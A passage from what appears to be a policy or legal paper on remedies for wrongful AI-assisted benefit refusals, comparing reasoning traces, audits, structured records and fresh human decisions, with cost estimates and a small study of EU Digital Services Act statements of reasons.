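To show the limits of software checks, Brandes invented a decision to label a product as a medical device in a dataset, then wrote a false record of it. In the invented case, an AI system and one of the three human reviewers had disagreed with the label. The false record showed both as agreeing and described the decision as unanimous. It passed all four of Brandes's mechanical checks, and a reader would have found it adequate. Only a comparison with the reviewing platform's log would have revealed that it was false.

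Another invented record truthfully described a mistake. The rule applied only to changes made after a clinical trial had started, and the dates in the record showed that this change came before. The record passed the same checks, but anyone who applied the rule to the dates could find the error. Similarly, a record that listed the doctor's note with its date and then found no earlier medical evidence would make the claimant's appeal very easy.

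Real organisations may not fill in such forms carefully. Brandes examined 25 public statements in which online platforms explained restrictions on content or accounts under the EU's Digital Services Act. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for the facts. The sample was small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the results. Brandes did not test whether a fuller record helps people challenge decisions more successfully.

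### Four remedies for one refusal

The claimant in the invented case needs to correct the finding about medical evidence, learn about the point on adjustments and get a new decision. The four remedies do different parts of this work:

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it cannot correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The claimant's ignorance of the adjustments point | The refusal itself, or any influence the trace omits | Little for storage, more for access and expert tests |
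| Audit report | A fault that affects many files, such as missed handwritten notes | An isolated error in this file | A large fixed sum, spread over all claims |
| Structured record | A letter that omits a ground, the rule or the route of appeal | False entries, unless someone checks other records | Staff time on every claim |
| Fresh decision by a person | The result of this claim | The model's fault, or other people's refusals | Staff time on every appeal |

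Of these, only a fresh decision can directly give the claimant the benefit. Pasquale would want a person to do the reasoning in many such cases anyway. That person should read the file before seeing the model's draft, or they may repeat its mistake. An official's decision can also reflect prejudices the official does not notice. The claimant should know about the adjustments point before the new decision, and could learn of it from the trace or an accurate structured record.

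Having people decide appeals is expensive. Nevada estimated that a ruling took three hours without its drafting tool, which is $150 per appeal at an assumed staff cost of $50 an hour. An audit that cost $400,000 and covered 50,000 claims would cost $8 per claim. The audit is much cheaper per person, but most of its benefit goes to future claimants.

An authority could use fresh decisions as part of an audit. Suppose officials decide 300 randomly chosen claims without seeing the model's answers, which takes 900 hours, and disagree with the model on 30. The disagreement rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. The officials may be wrong, so someone would have to re-examine those 30 files. The authority could then correct any wrongful refusals among them and look for a common cause, such as handwritten notes.
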